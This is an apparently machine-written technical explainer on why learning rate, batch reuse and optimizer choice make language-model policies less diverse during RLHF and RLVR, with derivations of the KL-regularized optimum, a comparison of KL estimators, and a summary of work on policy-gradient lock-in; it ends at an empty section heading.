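# How learning rate, sample reuse and optimizer choice concentrate language model policies in reinforcement learning

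## The training loop and what counts as too much concentration

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards responses that people prefer. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect human judgements on which of two responses is better and train a separate reward model to predict those judgements. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this method and a newer, related one, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with a program that checks, for example, the final answer to a mathematics problem.

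Models often give less varied responses after this training. Developers want some of that narrowing, because the training is meant to make poor responses less likely. But the amount may also depend on settings unrelated to anyone's preferences: the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), sample reuse (how many updates developers make from each batch of responses), and the optimizer (the rule that turns a gradient into an update). To separate the wanted narrowing from the rest, we need to define how much concentration the training objective itself implies.

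### One iteration of the loop

Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a language model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning this model is the policy. A frozen copy from the start of training, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as an anchor, and the standard objective trades reward against distance from it:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

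Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

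An iteration begins with generation. The policy writes one or several responses to each prompt in a batch, the reward model scores them, and the reference model computes the probability of the same text. In the classic arrangement the program folds the KL penalty into the score, so that each response carries the reward

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)+\beta\,\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

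A score of 3 means little until one knows what the policy usually scores on that prompt, so the program subtracts a baseline and calls the difference the advantage. The algorithms differ in their choice of baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) draws $K$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the mean of the others:

$$A(x,y_k)=R(x,y_k)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq k}R(x,y_i).$$

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains another network, the value model, to predict the eventual reward from each token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value model. It subtracts the mean reward of a group of responses from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation.

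REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, then weights each response's log probability by its advantage and follows the gradient:

$$g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Responses that beat their baseline become more likely and the rest less likely. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that a baseline reduces the gradient's noise without changing its expected value, as long as it does not depend on the response itself. This is why RLOO excludes a response's own reward when computing that response's baseline.

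A developer could take one step along $g$, throw the batch away and sample again. Generation is expensive, though, so PPO and GRPO often take several steps on the same batch. After the first of those steps the policy has changed, and the responses now come from an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO corrects for the mismatch token by token with the ratio $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, and maximizes

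$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big].$$

On the first step every ratio equals 1, and the gradient is the REINFORCE gradient computed with PPO's advantages. On later steps, the clip sets the gradient to zero for any token whose ratio has already moved more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the direction its advantage favours. Such a token can still drift further, because updates on other tokens change the same parameters. The clip also limits movement from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which the program refreshes at every iteration, rather than from the reference model. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token's probability could therefore grow by a factor of 38 over twenty iterations without its ratio ever leaving the band.

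Lambert puts common practice for language models at one to four gradient steps per batch. Other areas of reinforcement learning use many more. The defaults in OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, the documentation of a general teaching library, allow up to 80 policy steps per batch, with a stopping rule based on approximate KL. Asynchronous training also produces old samples, even without deliberate reuse, because some machines generate samples while others update the policy. Staleness is the number of updates between the policy that generated a sample and the current policy. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, for example, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20.

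### From gradient to parameter change

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step proportional to the gradient. With learning rate $\eta$, and a plus sign because the program is maximizing,

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,g.$$

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the root of the second:

$$m_t=b_1m_{t-1}+(1-b_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=b_2v_{t-1}+(1-b_2)g_t^2,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+c}.$$

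The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero ($\hat m_t=m_t/(1-b_1^t)$, and likewise for $v$), and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW, the usual variant for language models, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. On the first update, $\hat m$ equals $g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its absolute value, so every parameter moves by almost exactly $\eta$, however small its gradient. Later, a parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign still moves by about $\eta$ per update, while one whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less.

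Multiplying every reward and $\beta$ by ten doesn't change the best policy, which depends only on the ratio $r/\beta$. It does make SGD's steps ten times longer, while Adam's barely change. The effect of a given learning rate therefore depends on the scale of the reward under SGD, but hardly at all under Adam.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) gives a full set of working values. It reproduces an early OpenAI experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, using AdamW at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, batches of 512 responses, four passes over each batch, $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\beta=0.05$. A million responses then makes about 1,950 batches and 7,800 parameter updates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses a smaller rate, $10^{-6}$, and also four passes, but splits each set of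 256 responses into mini-batches of 32, so the policy is updated 32 times before it generates new responses, compared with four times in the Reddit experiment.

$J$ does not include the learning rate, the number of passes or the optimizer. If $J$ had a unique maximum and training reached it, these settings would affect how long training took but not the final policy.

### The KL-regularized optimum

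For positive $\beta$ the maximum is unique, and one can write it down. Take a single prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. Define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

the reference model with each response's probability tilted by its reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Put this into the objective and the reference probabilities cancel:

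$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z+\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when its two arguments agree, so $\pi^*$ is the sole maximizer, and any other policy falls short by

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

In *Regularization*, Lambert derives the same result by the same completion and interprets it to mean that maximizing the RLHF objective is the same as minimizing the divergence from a fixed target distribution.

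Because the gap is scaled by $\beta$, a policy two nats from the optimum loses only 0.1 in objective value at $\beta=0.05$. By comparison, the scores of the smallest reward model that Huang and colleagues trained had a standard deviation of about 1.7 on validation data. A shortfall of 0.1 would go unnoticed on a training curve, so a policy can look finished while its distribution is still far from $\pi^*$.

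From the formula for $\pi^*$, the odds between any two responses are

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy therefore keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded responses, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model is three times as likely to produce one of two equally rewarded summaries as the other, the optimal policy is too. A trained policy that is thirty times as likely to produce it is more concentrated than the objective can explain.

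When rewards differ, the exponential can change the odds enormously at the coefficients people use. Huang and colleagues show two summaries of one Reddit post, from the model before and after PPO, with reward scores of −3.4 and 2.9. At $\beta=0.05$, that difference multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring summary by $e^{126}$, or roughly $10^{54}$. A policy that almost always gives one kind of answer may therefore be doing what its objective implies, so low diversity after RLHF is not by itself evidence about the learning rate.

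At the optimum $\pi^*$, the penalized reward $R(x,y)$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response to a prompt, so each leave-one-out advantage in RLOO is zero. If a run uses fresh samples and includes the penalty in the reward, its gradient estimate is also zero there, so it doesn't push the policy away. The tests against a known optimum examine whether real runs reach $\pi^*$.

### When the KL coefficient is zero

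Lambert notes that many RLVR codebases switch the KL penalty off. The objective is then the expected reward, and every policy that puts all its probability on top-scoring responses maximizes it. If a hundred different derivations all end in the correct answer, a policy that always writes the same one earns the same expected reward as a policy that uses all hundred. Because the optimum isn't unique, it doesn't define how much concentration is too much. The starting point, the noise in the batches and the size of the steps determine which of these equally rewarded policies a run ends at.

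As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, $\pi^*$ approaches the reference model restricted to the best responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. This limit is a natural standard for how much sharpening is necessary, but an objective with $\beta$ exactly zero does not penalize sharpening beyond it.

Even when the optimum is unique and diverse, training can miss it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a model with two clusters of outputs, an "old" and a "new" one, and a target that keeps a fixed share on each. They prove that $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{target})$, the objective of the RLHF problem in the form above, is minimized at the correct shares. Yet a finite batch may contain no output from the old cluster, and the update then resembles one that ignores that cluster. Mixing in old samples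 with bounded weights prevents this without changing the objective. The paper is about forgetting, but its result also matters for diversity because sampling can lose a cluster that the objective would preserve.

### Entropy at equal KL

The usual measure of concentration is entropy, $H(\pi)=-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, which is zero for a policy that always gives the same response. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL ties the two quantities together:

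$$H(\pi)=\underbrace{-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}_{\text{cross-entropy to the reference}}-\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The cross-entropy measures how improbable the policy's responses are, on average, under the reference model. If two training runs end at the same KL, any difference in their entropy must equal the difference in their cross-entropy, so the run with lower entropy favours responses that are more likely under the reference model.

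A small example makes the point concrete. Let the reference model give response A probability 0.5 and each of ten other responses probability 0.05.

| Policy | KL to reference (nats) | Cross-entropy to reference | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference model itself | 0 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| All probability on A | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Spread evenly over the other ten | 0.693 | 3.00 | 2.30 |

Putting all the probability on A gives a KL of $\ln(1/0.5)=\ln 2$. Spreading it evenly over the other ten responses gives $\ln(0.1/0.05)$, which is also $\ln 2$. The first policy has collapsed to a single response, while the second is more varied than the model it came from. Two runs with the same KL can therefore differ greatly in diversity.

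If the reference model is uniform over $N$ responses, however, the cross-entropy is $\ln N$ for every policy, so equal KL forces equal entropy. Many toy problems in reinforcement learning start from a uniform policy. When that policy is the reference, they cannot show any sharpening at equal KL, regardless of the optimizer.

Excess sharpening can be defined in two ways. When $\beta$ is positive and known, it is concentration beyond that of $\pi^*$. A run can exceed that concentration either by moving too far along the path of reward-tilted policies $\pi_\lambda\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r}$ or by leaving that path, and this definition doesn't separate the two. The second definition isolates departures from the path by comparing the trained policy's entropy with that of the tilted policy whose strength $\lambda$ gives it the same KL. The claim that training settings sharpen a policy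 "at equal measured KL" refers to this second comparison.

The gap identity gives a check that needs no entropy estimate. With the two KL terms equal they cancel, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

So the tilted policy earns the highest mean reward available at its KL, and a run with excess sharpening must earn less at the same KL. But a policy that is too diffuse also earns less, so entropy is needed to tell the two cases apart.

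With right-or-wrong rewards the tilted family runs out of KL. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model gives a correct response. Even the strongest tilt only removes the wrong ones, which costs $\ln(1/p)$. For any policy that is always correct,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\ln\frac1p+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big).$$

Suppose a checker accepts A and five of the ten others in the example above, so that $p=0.75$. Removing only the wrong responses gives a KL of 0.288 nats from the reference and leaves an entropy of 1.17. A policy that always gives A has a KL of 0.693 nats. The extra 0.405 nats come from preferring A to the five other correct responses, which doesn't increase the reward. No tilted policy has a KL of 0.693 here, so we can't match the KL exactly, but the decomposition still measures the surplus. In RLVR, the reference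 model's success rate on a prompt therefore limits how much drift is justified. If it solves a problem half the time, the limit is 0.693 nats.

### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so every KL value for a language model is an estimate. The direct method averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is unbiased but noisy, and a small sample can give a negative estimate even though KL divergence is never negative. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes two alternatives that are never negative. One averages half the squared log ratio, $\tfrac12\big(\log\tfrac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big)^2$. The other adds $q-1$, which has mean zero, to the direct method, giving $(q-1)-\log q$, where $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$.

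Schulman compared the three KL estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the log ratio had a standard deviation twenty times the true value, compared with 1.4 times for the other two estimators. Half the squared log ratio was off by only 0.2% at that KL, but it was 25% too high at a true KL of 0.5. For two normal distributions of equal width, it overstates KL by half the square of the KL. RLHF runs often operate at a KL of tens of nats, where this error makes the estimate useless.

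Coste and colleagues used the squared version and found that most of their PPO runs stayed below 150. If the square applies to the log ratio of a whole response, the true KL is at most $\sqrt{2\times150}$, or about 17 nats, because the mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean. Huang and colleagues instead summed the plain log ratio over tokens and reported about 50 and 85 nats for two runs that had gone wrong, in summaries of at most 53 tokens. Comparing 150 with 85 directly would rank the two studies in the wrong order. Training code varies too, and the widely used library verl offers five ways of computing the penalty.

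The corrected estimator can underestimate KL when a policy collapses, because its correction averages to zero only if the sample includes responses that are likely under the reference model but very unlikely under the policy. If the policy puts all its probability on A, every sample is A, $q$ is 0.5 each time, and the estimator returns $0.5-1+0.693=0.193$. The true KL is 0.693, which the plain log ratio gives exactly. If the policy kept a tiny probability on the other responses, the estimator would be unbiased in theory but would still return about 0.193 in nearly every finite sample.

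Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, saw something similar in practice. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and estimated its KL from the starting model on 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, the plain log ratio gave 6.76 (standard deviation 0.16) and the corrected estimator gave 6.28 (standard deviation 2.54). They traced the larger spread, which was worst on neutral and negative prompts, to rare samples of negative reviews that were likely under the starting model. Their own estimator computes the exact KL over the vocabulary at each token of a sampled response, which keeps it unbiased and cut the standard deviation to 0.11.

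Leaving dropout on, or computing log probabilities at a different temperature from the one used for sampling, can spoil any of these estimates. Dropout randomly disables units during training, so the same token gets a different log probability at each pass and the KL becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues switch it off for this reason. They sample at temperature 0.7, which sharpens the distribution. If the log ratios are computed at temperature 1 on those samples, their average doesn't estimate the KL at either temperature.

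The same formulas also appear in the training objective, where their gradient matters. Shah and colleagues show that the plain log ratio gives an unbiased gradient when it enters the reward, but a gradient with mean zero, and therefore no penalty, when it enters the loss directly. GRPO implementations usually put the corrected estimator in the loss. On fresh samples this penalizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ at each token, the divergence in the opposite direction, so GRPO as commonly run does not have $\pi^*$ as its optimum. For a one-token response, the optimum becomes $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(c-r(y))$, where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded responses still keep their reference odds, but the tilt toward higher rewards is much gentler than exponential. GRPO also divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group but does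 not rescale the KL term, which weakens the penalty relative to the reward on prompts where the responses score nearly alike.

Reusing samples also biases the gradient of the KL penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that putting half the squared log ratio in the loss gives the correct gradient on fresh samples but a biased one on samples from an older policy. Shah and colleagues find that none of the four arrangements they studied is unbiased off-policy. An experiment that varies the number of passes over each batch therefore changes both how outdated the samples are and how biased the penalty's gradient is.

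Runs with the same $\beta$ can still reach different KLs, because the KL also depends on everything else in the configuration. The penalty's useful range is narrow. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, found poor results at coefficients of 0 and 2 and the best results around 0.01 to 0.02. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) reports that a fixed penalty per token made it hard to hit a chosen KL per episode, which led to a switch to a policy architecture that controls the KL directly. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes a neater solution from the earliest RLHF work on language models, which set a target KL and, after each update, raised $\beta$ by up to 2% if the measured KL was above the target or lowered it by up to 2% if it was below. Different seeds then reach the same KL. Few later studies of learning rates or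 optimizers have done this.

Two runs can have the same mean KL and still concentrate differently, because the reported figure is an average over prompts. Suppose that on every prompt the reference model again gives A a probability of 0.5 and each of ten other responses 0.05. One run collapses entirely onto A for half the prompts and stays unchanged on the rest. Another raises A to 0.89 on every prompt. Both have a mean KL of 0.347, but the mean entropy is 0.92 in the half-collapsed run and 0.60 in the other. The half-collapsed run therefore looks more diverse, even though it gives the same response every time on half its prompts. Only per-input diversity, which compares several responses to the same prompt, or the spread of KL and entropy across prompts would reveal this collapse.

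## Theory: why step size and noise can sharpen a policy

The objective does not contain the learning rate, so the learning rate can change the final policy only by changing the path that training takes. One explanation is that training estimates the gradient from a handful of responses, and errors in that estimate move the policy even where the true gradient is zero. The simplest example is a policy with only two possible responses. This example is worked out from the definitions above and is not a result from the literature.

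### Two responses with the same reward

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and both earn reward $r$. The policy has one parameter per response, a logit, and a softmax gives $p=\pi(A)=e^{\theta_A}/(e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B})$. The log-odds are then $z=\theta_A-\theta_B=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Each update uses $m$ sampled responses, a constant baseline $b$, a learning rate $\alpha$ (the $\eta$ of the SGD rule above) and an exact KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. Because the rewards are equal, the KL-regularized optimum is the reference model, and $d=z-z_{\text{ref}}$ measures how far the policy is from it.

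Per unit of advantage, a sample of A raises $\theta_A$ by $1-p$ and lowers $\theta_B$ by the same amount, so the log-odds rise by $2(1-p)$. A sample of B lowers them by $2p$. The average movement is

$$p\cdot2(1-p)-(1-p)\cdot2p=0,$$

and its variance is

$$p\cdot4(1-p)^2+(1-p)\cdot4p^2=4p(1-p).$$

The noise in one update, after averaging over $m$ samples and multiplying by the advantage and the learning rate, has variance $4v\alpha^2(r-b)^2/m$, where $v = p(1-p)$.

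The penalty pulls the other way. The derivative of the KL with respect to $p$ is exactly $d$, and $p$ changes at rate $v$ with $\theta_A$ and $-v$ with $\theta_B$, so the penalty moves the log-odds by $-2\alpha\beta vd$. Together,

$$d_{t+1}=(1-2\alpha\beta v)\,d_t+\text{noise}.$$

While $d$ stays small, $v$ is nearly constant. The variance $V$ of $d$ then settles where the pull balances the noise:

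$$V=(1-2\alpha\beta v)^2V+\frac{4v\alpha^2(r-b)^2}{m}$$

$$4\alpha\beta v(1-\alpha\beta v)\,V=\frac{4v\alpha^2(r-b)^2}{m}$$

$$V=\frac{\alpha(r-b)^2}{\beta m(1-\alpha\beta v)}\approx\frac{\alpha(r-b)^2}{\beta m}.$$

With $\beta=0.05$ and $r-b=m=1$, the variance is 0.2 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 1 at a learning rate of 0.05. If A and B are equally likely under the reference model, a drift of one standard deviation makes one of them about 1.6 times as likely as the other at the lower rate and 2.7 times as likely at the higher rate.

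The approximation is close at the lower learning rate but too small at the higher one. The noise and the pull both weaken as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so the policy stays near those extremes for longer. For an even reference, letting $v$ vary gives variances of 0.22 at the lower rate and 1.6 at the higher one. The relative gap between the two rates is even larger in short runs, because the variance initially grows with the square of the learning rate. After 1,000 updates, the simple formula gives 0.08 and 0.92.

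This drift increases the KL without raising the mean reward, which is $r$ for every policy. The KL averages about $vV/2$, which at even odds is 0.025 nats at the lower rate and 0.125 at the higher.

Entropy can fall by more than the KL. Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.8 and $V$ is 0.2. The policy spends more time where the probabilities are lopsided, so its average probability of A rises to 0.81. On average, the drift produces a KL of 0.016 nats but lowers entropy by 0.029 nats, from 0.50. The extra loss comes from the cross-entropy term, because the policy moves on average towards the response that was more likely under the reference model.

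The learning rate and the KL coefficient enter $V$ only through the ratio $\alpha/\beta$, so raising both fivefold leaves the spread unchanged. On prompts where the responses differ in reward, though, the larger $\beta$ also weakens the tilt towards the better ones. If two runs have the same total KL, the run with the higher learning rate will have more KL from drift and less from the tilt towards reward. In this way, the model supports the claim about sharpening at equal measured KL.

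Reusing a batch has much the same effect as a higher learning rate. After one small step the probability ratios are still close to 1, so a second unclipped pass over the same responses repeats almost the same movement, error included. With $k$ passes, the noise and the pull both grow $k$ times, and

$$V\approx\frac{k\alpha(r-b)^2}{\beta m}.$$

Five passes at a learning rate of 0.01 produce the same spread as one pass at 0.05. Five updates on five fresh batches do not, because their errors are independent and partly cancel. (Staleness has its own model and scaling laws, which belong with the experiments on reuse.)

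Clipping breaks the equivalence between extra passes and a larger learning rate, but only once the ratio reaches the edge of its band. For a single sampled response with even odds and a clip range of 0.2, ignoring the penalty, the ratio leaves the band on the ninth pass at a learning rate of 0.05 and after about forty passes at 0.01. Further passes then add nothing, whereas a larger learning rate would have moved the policy further in one step. At the one to four passes that Lambert describes as common, the clip would never take effect in this example. A language model can reach the edge sooner because its tokens share parameters.

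A perfect baseline, $b=r$, removes the noise, so $V=0$. RLOO achieves this whenever all the sampled responses to a prompt earn the same reward, since each response's baseline then equals its own reward. When only some responses are correct, the noise remains. Two different correct derivations both receive a positive advantage, and whichever the program happens to sample more often gains probability relative to the other.

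Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, used policy gradient with no baseline to train a one-layer transformer to find paths through a random graph of 100 nodes. The reward was 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. They prove that the policy-gradient loss in this case is the same as the loss of ordinary supervised training on the model's own correct outputs. Diversity fell throughout training, even after the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. The two-response model may explain this, because at perfect accuracy every sample still earns 1 against a baseline of 0, so $r-b$ stays at 1 and the drift continues with no reward left to gain. A KL penalty preserved diversity, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. They measured diversity over training steps rather than at matched KL, so their result is evidence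 for the drift but not for the stronger claim about equal KL.

### When a policy locks onto a poor response

With unequal rewards, noise can also cost reward. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, examined this in bandit problems, where the policy picks one of a few actions and receives a reward at once. An action plays the part of a whole response. Most of their results concern the natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects each step for the shape of the probability distribution. For a softmax policy, the correction amounts to dividing by the probability of the sampled action:

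$$\theta(a)\leftarrow\theta(a)+\alpha\,\frac{r(a)-b}{\pi(a)}.$$

The sign of $r(a)-b$ matters most. If the baseline is lower than every reward, any sampled action becomes more likely, even a bad one. The policy is then more likely to sample that action again and raise its probability further, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. With a high baseline, the policy lowers the probability of the action it just sampled and keeps exploring.

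To show that noisier gradients don't fully explain this, they compared baselines with equal gradient variance. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline give equally noisy gradients. Three actions had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy began with less than 1% probability on the best one. With the lower baseline, some of the fifteen runs settled on the action with reward 0.7. With the higher baseline, all fifteen reached the best action, though more slowly. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed.

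Step size changes how often this happens. In a two-action problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, Chung and colleagues ran 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share that ended on the worthless action rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased. They also prove that the policy picks the bad action forever with probability at least

$$(1-e^{\theta_0})(1-e^{\theta_0+\alpha b})^{-1/(\alpha b)}$$

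when the log-odds of the good action start at $\theta_0\le0$ and $b$ is negative. For $\theta_0=-1$ and $b=-1$, this bound is 1% at a learning rate of 0.1 and 55% at a learning rate of 1. It is positive at every learning rate, so small steps make the failure rarer without ruling it out.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this into a general criterion. Suppose the policy happened to sample action $a$ at every step. How fast would its probability approach 1? The committal rate is the fastest power of $t$ at which the remainder vanishes:

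$$\kappa(a)=\sup\Big\{c\ge0:\ \limsup_{t\to\infty}\,t^{c}\,[1-\pi_t(a)]<\infty\Big\}.$$

The probability of drawing $a$ at every step is the product of all the $\pi_t(a)$. If $1 - \pi_t(a)$ shrinks like $1/t$, the product is zero and the policy eventually samples another action. If it shrinks exponentially, the product is positive and the policy may never try anything else. Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action.

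Without a baseline, the natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate, and so does a gradient rescaled to a fixed length at each step. Adam also normalizes its steps, parameter by parameter, so this result is suggestive for the optimizer experiments. The plain softmax gradient has a rate of exactly 1, because its step is proportional to $1-\pi(a)$ and shrinks as the policy becomes certain. With exact gradients, the ranking reverses and the two faster methods are better. Mei and colleagues show that an algorithm without outside information about which action is best can either reach the best action with certainty, at a rate no faster than $1/t$, or converge faster but sometimes to the wrong action.

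*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural gradient reaches the best action with certainty if the baseline is the policy's current expected reward. This baseline makes the updates gentler, and a below-average action now loses probability when the policy samples it. The variance of the gradient is unbounded with or without the baseline. With noisy rewards, the proof also needs a learning rate proportional to the probability of the sampled action and to the distance of its reward from the mean, so the steps shrink as the policy concentrates.

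RLOO, GRPO and PPO all use baselines meant to approximate that expected reward, so the worst failures above do not necessarily carry over to them. But if rewards rise faster than a value model learns to predict them, its baseline will be too low, which could still make the policy commit early to actions it happens to sample. The lock-in proofs also leave out the KL penalty, which would keep pulling a policy back from certainty, so they apply most closely to RLVR runs with $\beta=0$. Even there, they describe a table of separate actions rather than a network with shared parameters.

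### Collapse without noise

Noise is not the only cause, however, because the exact gradient can also concentrate a policy. For a softmax with one logit per response, the gradient of expected reward for response $i$ is

$$\pi(i)\,\big(r(i)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's mean reward. In the two-response model $\bar r$ equals $r$, so the gradient is zero. Once some other responses fail, $\bar r$ is lower than $r$ and both good responses gain. The likelier one gains faster, in proportion to its probability. A preference of 2 to 1 in the reference model therefore widens, even though the rewards are equal and no sampling has taken place. The KL-regularized optimum would have kept it at 2 to 1.

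Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, build a worst case from this effect and call the result coverage collapse, where coverage means how readily a policy produces the best response. Their example has one prompt. The reference model gives probability 1/6 to the best response, which earns a reward of 1, and 1/3 to a runner-up that earns slightly less, $1-3\delta$. About $1/\delta$ worthless responses share the remaining half of the probability. Training starts from the reference model and uses REINFORCE with exact gradients.

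At first the mean reward is about one half, so the logits of both good responses rise, the runner-up's about twice as fast. The worthless responses become less likely, and the mean reward soon climbs close to $1-3\delta$, almost entirely because of the runner-up. The best response now has only a tiny edge over the mean, and the gradient for its logit is that edge times its probability, which has also become tiny. Learning therefore stalls for a long time before the best response recovers.

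The theorem holds for $\delta\le1/64$, any learning rate $\alpha$ up to 1/5 and any KL coefficient, including zero. If the policy ever comes within $\delta$ of the maximum reward and stays there, the best response must earlier have had a probability below $7e^{-1/(4\sqrt\delta)}$. The whole process takes at least

$$\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\delta)}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt\delta}$$

updates, and the expected reward rises throughout the collapse. The table evaluates these bounds at a learning rate of 0.2.

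| Tolerance $\delta$ | Reward gap between best and runner-up | Best response's probability falls below | Minimum updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.047 | no useful bound | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 1 in 390 | 680 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 1 in 10,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 1 in 10 billion | 57 billion |

The guaranteed collapse is thus dramatic only when the two good responses have nearly equal rewards. A policy that ends up with the runner-up would then lose almost no reward, but it would give only one good answer instead of two.

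"Any KL coefficient" also needs a qualification. Huang, Jiang and colleagues show that the policy can stay within $\delta$ of the maximum only if $\beta\le3\delta/\ln4$, about 0.002 at $\delta=0.001$. The theorem doesn't cover a stronger penalty, because its optimum is too close to the reference model to meet the target. With no penalty, the minimum number of updates grows much faster and exceeds $10^{25}$ at $\delta=0.001$.

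The measured KL would not reveal the collapse. A policy that has collapsed onto the runner-up has a KL of $\ln3=1.10$ nats from the reference model, less than the $\ln6=1.79$ nats of a policy that always gives the best response. The reward-tilted policy with a KL of 1.10 gives the best response 77% of the time and has an entropy of 0.54 nats, whereas the collapsed policy's entropy is close to zero. By the second definition above, the collapse is excess sharpening at equal KL, though a long training run would eventually undo it.

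Smaller steps don't help. The policy follows much the same path more slowly, because the minimum number of updates is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also ran a milder version of the example, in which the second-best response had a reward of 0.8 and the best response had an initial probability of 1/16. They tried learning rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and the largest improved the reward fastest. Even then, REINFORCE with a fixed reference needed 7,364 exact-gradient steps to reach a reward of 0.99.

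Noise and step size are therefore sufficient to sharpen a policy but not necessary. Exact gradients with small steps can also produce excess concentration, so an experiment must vary the learning rate to show that the learning rate caused it.

### Resetting the reference

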